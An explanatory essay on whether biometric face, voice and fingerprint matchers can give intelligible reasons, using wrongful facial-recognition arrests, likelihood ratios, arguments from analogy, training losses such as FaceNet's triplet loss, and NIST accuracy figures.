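# Can Face, Voice and Fingerprint Matchers Give Reasons That People Can Follow?

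## What would count as a matcher giving a reason?

A biometric matcher is a program that judges whether two samples, such as face photographs, voice recordings or fingerprints, come from the same person. Phones use matchers to unlock for their owners, border gates use them to compare travellers with their passports, and police use them to search millions of stored pictures for an unknown suspect. Modern matchers rely on neural networks, programs that learn from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They are often more accurate than people, but their output is usually a number, and it is not obvious what anyone can do with a number except accept or reject it.

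In September 2023, face recognition software at the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger, a truck driver, with "M.E.", a man the casino had barred months earlier for sleeping on the premises. Guards handcuffed Killinger and called the police. Killinger had a valid driver's license in his own name. The casino showed the officer, Richard Jager, a copy of M.E.'s license, which described a man five years older and 50 pounds lighter than Killinger, of a different height, and with hazel eyes instead of blue. Jager saw two similar faces and a match result of 100 percent. He decided that Killinger probably had a contact at the motor vehicle department and two licenses under two names, and arrested him. Fingerprints taken at the jail confirmed Killinger's identity. This account comes from the *Complaint* (2025) against Jager by Killinger's lawyer, Keyser-Cooper. It gives one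 side, but much of it rests on Jager's own body camera footage.

Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes some of that footage. Killinger protests that it isn't him, Jager remarks on the fancy technology, Killinger asks whether he can't figure it out, and Jager answers that it says 100 percent. The guards had also told Jager that Killinger looked exactly like M.E., but that was their own opinion. The only explanation anybody in the room had for the software's match was "100 percent."

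### From two pictures to a number

A matcher uses a neural network to turn each sample into a list of numbers called an embedding, which lawyers and police manuals tend to call a "template". In training, the network learns to place samples of the same person close together and samples of different people far apart. The program then compares the lists rather than the samples themselves. Real embeddings typically contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

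Suppose a program turns photograph A into (0.6, 0.8), photograph B into (0.8, 0.6) and photograph C into (1, 0). Programs commonly compare such lists using cosine similarity. For lists of length one, like these, the similarity score is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers. A and B score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and A and C score 0.6 + 0 = 0.6. If each list is drawn as an arrow from the same point, A and B are about 16 degrees apart, and A and C about 53. Someone, usually the vendor or the operator, must also choose a threshold, the score above which the program declares a match. At a threshold of 0.9, only A and B match. At 0.5, A and C match too, although their score is still 0.6.

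The percentage a police officer sees can be even further removed from this. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and a vendor might stretch it evenly onto a scale from 0 to 100. A and B would then be a "98 percent match", and A and C, which the matcher rejects, would still be an "80 percent match".

In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, on a charge of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. According to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*, the investigating officer's notes recorded a "93% match". Dillon is now suing with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) explains over several pages what such a figure means. Some systems show scores as percentages and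 others as numbers up to 1,000. Whichever scale a system uses, a 93 percent match does not mean there is a 93 percent chance that the candidate is the suspect.

A matcher used for verification compares one sample with one other, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. A matcher used for identification searches a whole database for a match to one sample. The casino used identification to search its list of barred guests, and the police also used identification in Dillon's case. FACES, the Florida system that the Jacksonville sheriff's office uses, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022.

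In either use, a matcher can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. At some threshold the two rates are equal, and engineers use this value, the equal error rate, to compare matchers. Few operators would want to run a system at that threshold. A bank that fears fraud will tolerate turning away some customers, while a detective who wants leads may tolerate more false matches.

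A false match rate of one in a million is nearly negligible for a single verification, but the same matcher run over 38.5 million pictures of strangers will accept about 38 of them. Systems like FACES return a list of candidates, which the ACLU notes can run to dozens or hundreds of faces. The right person may be far down the list or missing altogether. If the right person is missing, everyone on the list is innocent but looks something like the suspect, because the system selects faces by resemblance.

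The same arithmetic may help with an odd disagreement in Reno. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the casino's security director put the system's false positive rate at around 10 percent, while a former guard swore that it was closer to 50. Neither figure looks like a false match rate. They seem to be shares of alerts, which is a different thing. Take made-up numbers: 10,000 visitors in a day, 1,000 faces on the barred list, and a matcher that errs on one different-person pair in a million. That is ten million comparisons and about ten false alerts. If ten barred guests also walk in and the system catches them all, half the day's alerts are wrong, and the matcher is still performing exactly as advertised. (The guard also described false alerts at 100 percent between people with no physical resemblance. That would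 be harder to excuse.)

What somebody in Jager's position needs to know is how strongly a score favours one person over two. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = P(evidence | same person) ÷ P(evidence | two different people)

Each P is the probability of getting this evidence if the statement after the bar is true. Suppose that scores around 0.96 turn up in 20 of every 100 same-person pairs and in 1 of every 10,000 different-person pairs. The ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.0001, or 2,000. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of a match before the score gives the odds after it. If a traveller at a gate starts at even odds of being the passport's owner, the odds become 2,000 to 1. If a driver is picked out of a million, with nothing else to connect him to the crime, the odds start at about one to a million and rise to about one to 500. The same score therefore makes the traveller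 almost certainly the passport's owner but leaves the driver very probably innocent.

Even Biometric Update, a trade publication, treats the difference between a similarity score and a probability as elementary. It is otherwise critical of the brief that the ACLU and the Innocence Project filed in the Reno case, calling several of its claims contentious or questionable.

### Cause, reason and track record

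Someone who asks why a matcher matched two pictures may want to know what made the program output "match", what grounds there are for believing the pictures show the same person, or whether the system is usually right. People switch between these questions without noticing, partly because "the score was 0.96" can serve as an answer to any of them.

If a border gate has a threshold of 0.9, a score of 0.96 explains why it opened, since it would have stayed shut at 0.85. Whether the score also gives someone a reason to believe the match is correct depends on what they know. An engineer who knows how often similar cameras produce such scores for images of the same person and of different people can turn 0.96 into a likelihood ratio. The traveller can't, and learns only that the score was high enough. The score is not evidence that the system is reliable until someone establishes the traveller's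 identity another way. If a fingerprint check then confirms it, the match counts as one correct result among the thousands of cases that a decent test needs.

With all that extra knowledge, the sentence does all three jobs, but without it the sentence may do none. Suppose a search returns the fifty nearest faces whatever their scores, and an analyst picks one because of the chin. A score of 0.96 beside that face did not produce the identification. If nobody has measured what 0.96 means for footage of this quality, the score gives no grounds for believing the identification either. It is also no evidence of the system's record, since nobody yet knows who the man is. The ACLU describes a similar case from 2015, in which a FACES search on a poor photograph in a fifty-dollar crack cocaine case returned Willie Allen Lynch with a low level of confidence, and an analyst still sent his picture to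 officers as the likely perpetrator. It is very unlikely that the score persuaded the analyst.

In Reno, Jager relied mostly on the software's track record, or on his impression of it. He told his supervisor that he doubted Killinger's story "because their software is pretty cool", but he had no figures. The former guard later swore to receiving up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100 percent. If that is true, a 100 percent alert at the Peppermill was poor grounds for an arrest, even if the same software had done very well in a laboratory. There is a separate dispute about whether a very good record alone can justify belief, but Jager had no such record to rely on.

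He could see the resemblance for himself, but that was at best a partly independent second reason. The software had selected Killinger because he looked like M.E., so a person who then agrees that the two look alike is largely relying on the same evidence again. The ACLU makes this point about witnesses who pick a software-generated suspect out of a photo array, and it applies to officers and guards too.

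### The premise that a bare score leaves out

To argue that two photographs show one person because they are alike is to argue from similarity, and the form of such arguments has a literature of its own. The mathematician James Franklin discusses it in a survey of why legal reasoning resists computers. There Franklin (2012), in *How much of commonsense and legal reasoning is formalizable?*, adopts a scheme from the philosopher Guarini (2004), in *A Defence of Non-Deductive Reconstructions of Analogical Arguments*. Slightly reworded, with *a* and *b* as the things compared, it goes like this:

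1. *a* has certain features.
2. *b* has the same features.
3. *a* is X in virtue of those features.
4. As far as those features go, *a* and *b* deserve the same treatment.
5. So *b* is X.

Franklin's example is a lawsuit over a baseball. In 2001 a fan had partly caught a record-breaking home run ball when a crowd knocked him down, and another man, who had no part in the scuffle, picked it up. The precedents raised were mostly about hunting, including a fox that one man was chasing when another killed it, and a harpooned whale that washed ashore. They resemble the baseball case because in each one somebody had gone some way towards taking possession of a thing but had not finished, and ownership depends on possession. The third premise states this connection, without which one could argue just as well from the colour of the ball.

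Let *a* be the casino's picture of M.E., let *b* be the camera's picture of Killinger, and let X be "a picture of M.E.". A score of 100 percent compresses something like the first two premises into the claim that the pictures agree a great deal, in features that nobody has listed. Nothing in the score corresponds to the third premise, the "in virtue of" one. The closest thing is the threshold, which amounts to a decision that this much agreement is enough. Any grounds for that decision are in test results that the officer has never seen.

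The scheme does not fit identity perfectly. Partial possession is part of what gives a person a claim to the ball, but features such as a nose are only signs of who someone is. So for matching, the third premise needs a weaker reading: these features mark the picture as M.E.'s because hardly anyone else has all of them. The premise is then a claim about frequencies, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong it is. Franklin takes a similar approach to the related problem of choosing which past cases to judge a new one by. He suggests measuring relevance by covariance, the degree to which one variable goes with another. For a matcher, this makes agreement in a feature relevant insofar as it goes with the two samples coming from the same person.

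Franklin also asked whether people who understand the subject must code such information by hand, or whether a system might find it for itself. For faces, networks now find features that go with identity, and they do it extremely well. But the features have no names, so although the third premise exists, in a sense, inside the matcher, an officer can't read it out and a suspect can't dispute it.

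The fourth premise can also fail. Driver's license photographs show people facing the camera in good light, but police often search them with grainy stills, as they did in Dillon's case. Agreement that would be strong evidence between two portraits may be much weaker evidence between a portrait and a grainy still, and a false match rate measured on portraits doesn't apply to these searches. Franklin describes this kind of difficulty as the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, each with its own success rate, and somebody has to decide which class matters.

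Guarini was arguing against the philosopher Bruce Waller, who had reconstructed arguments from analogy as deductions. In a valid deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion, and no further fact can weaken it. Guarini objects that this gives no adequate account of how arguments from analogy can be stronger or weaker. Jager handled the match as if it were a deduction, keeping the conclusion and treating the differences in eye colour and height and the 50-pound difference in weight as evidence of a conspiracy at the motor vehicle department. If Jager had treated the match as an argument that can be stronger or weaker, each difference should have weakened it. Some might have weakened it only slightly, since people put on weight and licenses go out of date, but the eye colour should have counted for more, because hazel eyes do not usually turn blue.

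Franklin has a related worry about the weight of evidence. A probability of 0.9 based on very little evidence may drop to 0.7 when one minor fact turns up, while a 0.9 based on a lot of evidence will hardly change. An officer who sees only the score cannot tell how much evidence supports it.

*The Distinctiveness Problem of Analogical Arguments* (Liao, 2024) defends a more radical view, that arguments by analogy reduce to ordinary arguments that don't need the claim of similarity. For matching, this seems roughly right. If we know that one person in ten million has a particular combination of scars, and both photographs show it, adding "and the pictures are similar" contributes nothing. A bare score gives only the claim of similarity, without any of the evidence that would support it.

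### Three tests for an explanation

A matcher might give an explanation along with its score, such as a sentence or a picture with the important regions highlighted. We can judge that explanation by three criteria. It is intelligible if a person without technical training can restate it, question it and argue against it. It is faithful if it correctly describes what the verdict depended on. It is discriminating if the similarity it points to is much more common between samples from one person than between samples from two different people. An explanation can meet any one of these criteria and fail the other two.

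The reason "Both faces have two eyes" is intelligible, but it does not discriminate, because it is true of nearly every pair of strangers. It isn't faithful either, since it is also true of the pairs that the matcher rejects.

Photographs A and B provide an example of an explanation that is only faithful. "The first numbers in the two lists contributed 0.48 to the score" is exactly true, and that 0.48 is half of the score that put the pair over the threshold. But an untrained person could not say whether it should have counted toward a match. The explanation also does not discriminate, at least in this tiny example, because the first numbers for A and C contributed 0.6 and that pair still failed.

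People do offer explanations that are only discriminating, though these sound stranger. Suppose someone challenges a match and the operator replies that another company's matcher scored the same pair at 0.97. If such scores are a thousand times more common when both samples come from one person than when they come from different people, the score is good evidence that the match is correct. But it is another number without an explanation, and it doesn't describe anything the first matcher did.

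How well a feature discriminates depends on who the alternatives are. Red hair narrows the candidates more in Nairobi than in Dublin. After a database search, the alternatives are the people the software picked out of millions because they look most like the suspect. A wide nose and a heavy brow might separate the suspect from most people in Florida but not from the man at the top of the list.

A case from North Dakota shows that an explanation in ordinary words can be easy to follow but weak. In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, over bank frauds in Fargo, after a face search by police in neighbouring West Fargo had produced her as a lead. The Fargo detective wrote in court documents that she appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. Anyone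 can understand that explanation and dispute it, as Lipps's lawyers have by pointing to differences in features, build and tattoos. But many women share a body type and hairstyle, and the explanation doesn't specify which facial features matched.

It would also have been a poor account of the software's result. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that the search used the photograph on a fake ID, and that Fargo detectives wrongly assumed the bank's surveillance pictures had also gone through the system. The detective seems to have been describing his own comparison, so he can't be faulted for misreporting the software's, but a judge who read the two together could easily have taken them for one finding. Prosecutors dropped the charges after bank records placed Lipps in Tennessee. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing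 in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city and the detective deny breaking the law or presenting the lead as a positive identification.

Of the three tests, the sociologist Elena Esposito would probably drop faithfulness, or at least loosen it a good deal. In *Transparency versus explanation*, Esposito (2021) argues that people explain their decisions all the time without disclosing what their neurons did. They offer a reformulation that makes sense to the listener. She thinks machines should do the same, and that the user's understanding of an explanation need not relate to the machine's inner processes.

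She is right that nobody wants a printout of the multiplications. A reason can also be good even if it played no part in the verdict. If an examiner later finds the same rare scar in both images of a matched pair, the scar supports the match whether or not the software responded to it. The scar is a new argument for the same conclusion, and it is misleading only if someone presents it as the software's reason.

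But Esposito also wants explanations to give people a form of control over what machines decide. For that, an explanation must be faithful enough that the reason it gives made a difference to the result, though it need not cover every step of the calculation. Suppose the Peppermill's software had included a caption saying that the two men had the same jaw, when the jaw had played no part in the score. Killinger could have shown Jager that the jaws were different, and the score would still have been 100 percent.

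## Why are matchers accurate but unable to say what they measured?

For decades, engineers built face matchers by choosing features that seemed to tell people apart, such as the spacing of the eyes or the shape of the nose, and writing programs to measure them. Such a matcher could at least have listed its measurements in words, because each one had a name. But it did not recognise faces very well. The philosopher Nagel (2023), in *Seeking Safety in Knowledge*, describes a model that finds 27 landmarks on a face by their local texture. It might need to track 100,000 sets of relationships among them, and it would still perform worse than humans.

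The matchers that succeeded measure things that nobody chose.

### Training without names

DeepFace, published by Facebook researchers in 2014, dropped the list of features. The researchers trained a neural network on 4.4 million photographs of 4,030 Facebook users to identify the person in each one. A program first turned every face to the front and scaled it to 152 by 152 pixels. The network then passed the pixels through nine layers of arithmetic, with 120 million adjustable numbers called parameters, and assigned a probability to each of the 4,030 people. The error for a photograph was the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right person, so a probability of 0.5 gave an error of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gave an error of 4.6. Training used a standard procedure called backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusted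 every parameter slightly in the direction that reduced it.

This procedure doesn't specify which features the network should use. If two users look alike, each correction strengthens whatever features pushed the network towards the right one and weakens those that pushed it towards the other. Such a feature might be an eyebrow or a relation between patches of shading that nobody has named.

It might also be a coincidence in the training photographs. Nagel imagines that all the training photographs of Robert Redford, and no others, have the same combination of colours in two pixels. A network with so many parameters could learn to recognise him by those two pixels and then fail on a new photograph of him. DeepFace's designers guarded against this by switching off a random half of the neurons in one layer at each training step, which makes it hard for the network to depend on any single coincidence.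 This seems to have worked, because the network did well on people it had never seen. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photographs from the web, it judged about 97 percent of pairs correctly, within half a percentage point of the human score. On faces from YouTube videos it reached 91.4 percent, while all earlier systems had scored below 80.

### Anchor, positive and negative

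DeepFace learned to tell 4,030 people apart, and its usefulness for other people's faces was a by-product. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) objected in *FaceNet* that this was indirect, since one could only hope that the network's internal numbers would suit new faces. They built a network at Google that learned the embedding directly.

Its training uses three photographs at a time. The anchor shows some person, the positive shows the same person in another photograph, and the negative shows somebody else. The anchor should end up closer to the positive than to the negative, with some room to spare. The triplet loss measures how far the network is from achieving this:

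L = Σ [ ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α ]₊

f(a), f(p) and f(n) are the embeddings of the anchor, the positive and the negative. The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance, which is calculated by subtracting one embedding from the other number by number, squaring the differences and adding them up. The margin α, which Schroff and colleagues set at 0.2, is the least by which the anchor's squared distance to the negative should exceed its squared distance to the positive. The small plus sign means that a total below zero counts as zero, and Σ means that the results for all the triplets are added up.

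Suppose two of the two-number photographs from the previous section, A at (0.6, 0.8) and B at (0.8, 0.6), show one woman, and a third, C at (1, 0), shows another. The squared distance from A to B is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and from A to C it is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. The bracket comes to 0.08 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −0.52, which counts as zero, so this triplet doesn't change the network. A photograph D of a third woman, at (0.28, 0.96), has a squared distance of 0.128 from A, so replacing C with D gives 0.08 − 0.128 + 0.2 = 0.152. D is already farther from A than B is, but not by the required margin of 0.2. Training will therefore adjust the parameters to move A and B closer together and D farther from A.

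Most triplets are as easy as A, B and C, so much of the skill is in finding harder ones. Mislabelled and badly lit pictures are common among the hardest negatives, and using these negatives early in training can make the network collapse, so that it gives every photograph the same list. Schroff and colleagues chose negatives like D, which are farther away than the positive but still inside the margin. They trained on batches of about 1,800 photographs, with about 40 of each person, drawn from 100 to 200 million face pictures of about 8 million people. Training took 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a cluster of computers.

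After training, the network turned any face into a list of 128 numbers, and photographs of one person formed a loose cluster. Each list is scaled to length one, so the squared distance between two lists runs from 0 to 4. In a set of difficult photographs, with strong shadows and turned heads, a threshold of 1.1 separated all the pairs correctly. This threshold is equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.45, or an angle of about 63 degrees. Two pictures of one person can be that far apart and still count as close because two random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart.

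FaceNet classified 99.63 percent of the pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild correctly. It rejected 13 pairs labeled as the same person, but Schroff and colleagues found that five of those labels were wrong.

The loss formula has no term for facial features such as noses. The only labels people supply are which photographs show the same person, and any set of measurements that arranges the faces equally well gets the same loss, whether or not anyone could describe it. The network can't produce a description of its measurements because its training didn't require one.

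Later designers mostly went back to DeepFace's approach of sorting the people in the training set, and added a margin to it. In ArcFace, which Jiankang Deng and colleagues introduced in 2019, each training person has a direction of their own, and the error for a photograph is

−log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) ÷ ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

where θ is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the right person's direction, the angles θⱼ are those to everybody else's directions, and s is a constant that sharpens the contrast. The margin m is 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. A photograph 16 degrees from the right direction therefore counts as if it were 45 degrees away, and the error becomes small only if the photograph is much closer to its own person than to anyone else. Each photograph competes against the whole training set at once, so nobody has to hunt for useful triplets. Some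 later versions also vary the margin with the quality of the picture. All this improved accuracy, but the labels still record only who is who.

### Voices and fingerprints

Recordings differ in length, so a voice matcher has to turn anything from a few seconds to several minutes of speech into a list of numbers of fixed length. One such list is the x-vector, which David Snyder and colleagues introduced in 2018. A program cuts the recording into overlapping slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the energy of each slice in different frequency bands. A network processes each slice together with its neighbours, then takes the average and spread of the results over the whole recording. Further layers turn these into an embedding of 512 numbers. Like DeepFace, the network learns by telling apart the people in its training set.

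Averaging makes a voice embedding even harder to put into words than a face embedding. A listener might support an identification by playing the moment when the speaker says "water" in an unusual way. That moment may well have affected the embedding, but the network has averaged it with every other slice of the recording, and the embedding does not record when anything happened. The network must also learn to ignore differences in sound that come from the telephone line, the room and often the language rather than from the speaker.

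Fingerprint examiners describe and compare prints by their minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork. Traditional matchers do much the same, storing the position and direction of each point, so they can show which points agreed. But lists of minutiae vary in length and are slow to compare, and in a poor-quality print the matcher may miss real points or find false ones.

Joshua Engelsma, Kai Cao and Anil Jain designed DeepPrint (2019) to avoid these problems. It turns a fingerprint into 192 numbers, which fit into 200 bytes. Half of them come from a branch of the network that learns from the general texture of the ridges. The other half come from a branch that, during training, must also produce a map of the minutiae. DeepPrint's training therefore uses named features, unlike FaceNet's, but the matcher compares only the 192 numbers, none of which is a ridge ending. In a search among 1.1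 million prints, DeepPrint, with an extra step to re-order its best candidates, ranked the right finger first 98.80 percent of the time and took 0.3 seconds. A leading commercial matcher was right 98.85 percent of the time and took 27 seconds. DeepPrint was about 90 times as fast with almost the same accuracy, but people could no longer check the comparison point by point.

### How accurate matchers are now

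The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main official tests. It tries developers' software on photographs that the developers have never seen. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) summarises the results for faces as of October 19, 2026, with one algorithm from each of 451 developers. Neurotechnology is one of the more accurate vendors, but the figures are NIST's. The miss rate in the table is the false non-match rate at a threshold chosen to give the stated false match rate.

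| Photographs compared | False match rate | Lowest miss rate | Median miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border webcam | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border webcam pictures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
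| Border webcam and unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The different-person pairs are always of the same sex, which makes them harder to tell apart than random pairs of strangers. For comparison, FaceNet in 2015 missed about 12 percent of same-person pairs on its developers' own test, at a false match rate of one in a thousand. Matchers have clearly improved since then, although the two tests used different photographs.

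The table also shows that accuracy depends heavily on which matcher a customer buys. With border webcam pictures, the median algorithm misses about 17 times as many people as the best one. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported on a newcomer that missed 1.08 percent in this test, several times the best rate, and still ranked 112th out of more than 350.

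In the talk *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of NIST illustrates what these rates mean in practice. He put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people and searched it with other photographs of himself, using ten algorithms. The portrait came first, with a high score, even when the search photograph showed him in shadow, in full profile or with his head tilted by 55 degrees. Most of the algorithms still failed on a few pictures. Grother claims that a face search will succeed 100 percent of the time if the algorithm is a recent, leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the picture, and its quality stays within limits he calls the "capture envelope". He adds caveats about twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and demographic differences.

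Grother also compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2014 gave them a score of 0.562 and failed to match them, while one from 2025 gave them 0.4118, a strong match. Each vendor has its own scale, and the lower score here is much stronger evidence that the photographs show the same person. With the older algorithm, about one in 500 pairs of photographs of different people scores as high as the Lennon pair did. With the newer one, fewer than one in two million do.

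Even the false match rate is an average over different kinds of people. Grother gives figures for one algorithm at a single threshold, where the nominal false match rate is about 1 in 33,000. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35, the rate is about 1 in 24,000 when both were born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana.

Everyone in the table cooperated with the camera or at least held still for it, which suspects on security footage seldom do. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates to good mugshots taken with an attendant present, and warned that accuracy would fall elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that accuracy on surveillance images is much lower and harder to measure.

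Conditions matter even more for voices and crime-scene fingerprints. By 2020, research systems had an equal error rate below 1 percent on interviews taken from YouTube. NIST's Speaker Recognition Evaluation is harder. Its 2021 round used telephone calls and video soundtracks in Cantonese, English and Mandarin, and in some pairs a person spoke one language in the first recording and another in the second. NIST also asks developers to report their voice matchers' scores as logarithms of likelihood ratios and penalises systems whose ratios are very inaccurate, which gives developers a reason to produce numbers that can serve directly as evidence.

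Latent prints, the marks that fingers leave on objects, are often smudged, incomplete or overlapping. In a large NIST evaluation in 2012, the best program ranked the right person first for about two thirds of the latent prints when given only the image. DeepPrint's 98.80 percent was for prints that people gave deliberately by rolling their fingers over a surface. The figures for latent prints and YouTube interviews are old, and the systems have improved since, so they mainly show how much accuracy depends on the samples.

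NIST tests the software as a black box and protects the vendors' trade secrets, so its results cannot show what the matchers measure. The main obstacle remains even when a design is public. Schroff and colleagues published a table of FaceNet's layers and their sizes, but it doesn't show what the seventeenth number in an embedding stands for. That number may not stand for anything, and the two-number example can show why.

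### Turning the lists without changing the scores

The lists A = (0.6, 0.8), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (1, 0) can be drawn as arrows from one point. Rotating all three arrows a quarter turn anticlockwise changes every list (x, y) into (−y, x), so A becomes (−0.8, 0.6), B becomes (−0.6, 0.8) and C becomes (0, 1). A and B still score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and A and C still score 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, so every verdict at every threshold stays the same. But the 0.6 that A and C score now comes entirely from the second numbers in their lists, whereas before the rotation it came entirely from the first.

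A quarter turn only swaps the two numbers and changes the sign of one, so each meaning moves to the other position, but a smaller turn mixes them. After a turn of about 37 degrees, A is at (0, 1), B at (0.28, 0.96) and C at (0.8, 0.6). A still scores 0.96 with B and 0.6 with C. If the first number used to measure the width of the nose, each new number is a blend of nose width and whatever the second number measured.

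FaceNet's embeddings have 128 numbers, so they can be rotated in 8,128 separate ways, one for each pair of axes. The triplet loss depends only on the distances between embeddings, so rotating them all together doesn't change it. ArcFace's loss also stays the same if the directions for the training people are rotated along with the embeddings of the photographs. So neither loss favors embeddings in which nose width, or any other feature, has its own number.

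When engineers update a matcher, the new network's lists are not automatically comparable with the old one's, even if both networks are excellent. Schroff and colleagues devised a form of training that used triplets mixing lists from both networks, so that an operator could bring in a new version without recomputing a whole database. This does not prove the point about rotation, because two networks trained separately usually differ by more than a rotation, but it shows how little the individual numbers mean outside the network that produced them.

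Even the length of an embedding is largely a matter of convenience. Schroff and colleagues tried embeddings of 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. That would be strange if each number stood for one natural feature of the face.

Nagel concludes that natural language cannot directly describe the characteristics behind the 128 dimensions. She thinks the dimensions are more like abstractions from geometry than like a choice among eight nose shapes. This is probably right about the individual numbers, but the rotation argument does not show that nothing in the embedding has a name. Suppose that heavy brows correspond to the direction (0.6, 0.8), so that a person's brow score is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. A gets 1, B gets 0.96 and C gets 0.6. After the quarter turn, the direction is (−0.8, 0.6), and applying these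 weights to the new numbers gives the same three scores. The embedding still records how heavy the brows are, but along a different direction. Researchers have found familiar attributes inside embeddings by searching for such directions.

The argument has another gap, because rotating the embeddings leaves the loss unchanged but may affect the rest of the training. Schroff and colleagues trained FaceNet with AdaGrad, a method that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. This could leave some individual numbers lined up with something recognisable. The symmetry of the loss means that single numbers need not have a meaning, but only experiments can show whether they do.

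### How many words it takes

If someone finds directions in an embedding for the nose, the brows and many other features, would a list of them be enough to account for a match? Measuring information in bits helps answer this. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ things. Singling out one of 8 billion people takes about 33 bits, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion.

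An attribute with four equally common values, such as four types of nose, gives two bits of information. Ten such attributes, if independent, give 20 bits, which makes 1,048,576 different descriptions. If 8 billion people were spread evenly across these descriptions, about 7,600 would share each one, so even ten accurate, well-chosen remarks about a face would not be enough to identify one person.

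Real attributes distinguish people less well because they are not independent and their values are not equally common. People with similar ancestry tend to share several attributes. Even if the attributes were independent, if each of the ten had a value that 70 percent of people share, about 2.8 percent of people would share all ten of those values. That is about 226 million people with the same description.

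Verification does not require singling out one person in 8 billion, so this argument does not show that words are too coarse for it. Two random strangers would agree on all ten ideal attributes about once in a million comparisons, which matches the false match rate in NIST's border tests. Ten ideal words would therefore do as well as a modern matcher at avoiding false matches.

The attributes would do far worse at matching two pictures of the same person. The best algorithm in the test with two border webcam pictures misses 0.28 percent of same-person pairs. For ten attributes to miss so few, each would have to be described the same way in both photographs 99.97 percent of the time, or all but once in about 3,600 comparisons. A describer would be unlikely to apply "wide nose" that consistently when the lens, light or expression changes. Adding attributes makes the problem worse. Exceeding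 33 bits takes 17 attributes with four values each. If a describer repeats each of them correctly 95 percent of the time, all 17 agree for only 42 percent of same-person pairs. Allowing a few disagreements would reduce the misses, but more strangers would also match.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows exactly where "wide" begins. In his 2012 survey of legal reasoning, Franklin discusses attempts to replace such words with numbers, such as calling a person tall to degree 0.6. These numbers have proved very hard to get from speakers, and they change with the context, since a big mosquito is smaller than a small elephant. A nose near the border between "medium" and "wide" may be labelled "medium" in one photograph and "wide" in the next. A matcher that compares continuous quantities doesn't have this problem, because a small change in the picture usually changes the score only slightly.

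Language can be more precise than this. We can say that a nose is 38 millimetres wide, or that a scar runs from the left eyebrow to the hairline. In the 1880s Alphonse Bertillon of the Paris police identified repeat offenders by eleven named body measurements. Fingerprint examiners can be more specific still, because they can give the type, position and direction of every ridge ending and fork. A matcher could even print its 128 numbers in a sentence as precise as the embedding, but nobody could argue with it. The limit on precision applies to short descriptions in ordinary words that an untrained person could restate and dispute.

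Such a description can still be part of the reason, and we can use the same arithmetic to work out how large a part. The score in the previous section's example has a likelihood ratio of 2,000, which is about 11 bits of evidence. Suppose there are four equally common nose types and the describer makes no mistakes. If two photographs also show the same type, that agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4, which is 2 bits. A caption reading "same type of nose" under the score might be true, and even faithful, but it would convey less than a fifth of the evidence. A rare scar could convey nearly all of it, but most people don't have one.

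### Likeness comes in degrees

The trouble with "wide" is part of a more general problem. Franklin (2013) argues in *Arguments Whose Strength Depends on Continuous Variation* that logic has concentrated on discrete symbols, which are either the same or different, and has neglected arguments that depend on degrees. In one of his examples, crimson is very like scarlet, and scarlet is very like vermilion, so crimson is somewhat like vermilion. The conclusion is weaker than the premises because likeness behaves like closeness in space, where two short steps may add up to a longer one. If *x* is *y* and *y* is *z*, however, then *x* is *z*, and adding more steps does not weaken the conclusion.

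A matcher calculates likeness but reports identity, which can lead to contradictions. With a threshold of 0.9, B and A match with a score of 0.96, and A and D match with 0.936. But B and D score only 0.8, so the matcher labels them different people. If a match really meant "the same person", the first two results would imply that B and D show the same person. The contradiction appears only when the scores are converted to "same" or "different". As measures of likeness they are consistent, with B about 16 degrees from A, A about 21 degrees from D, and B about 37 degrees from D.

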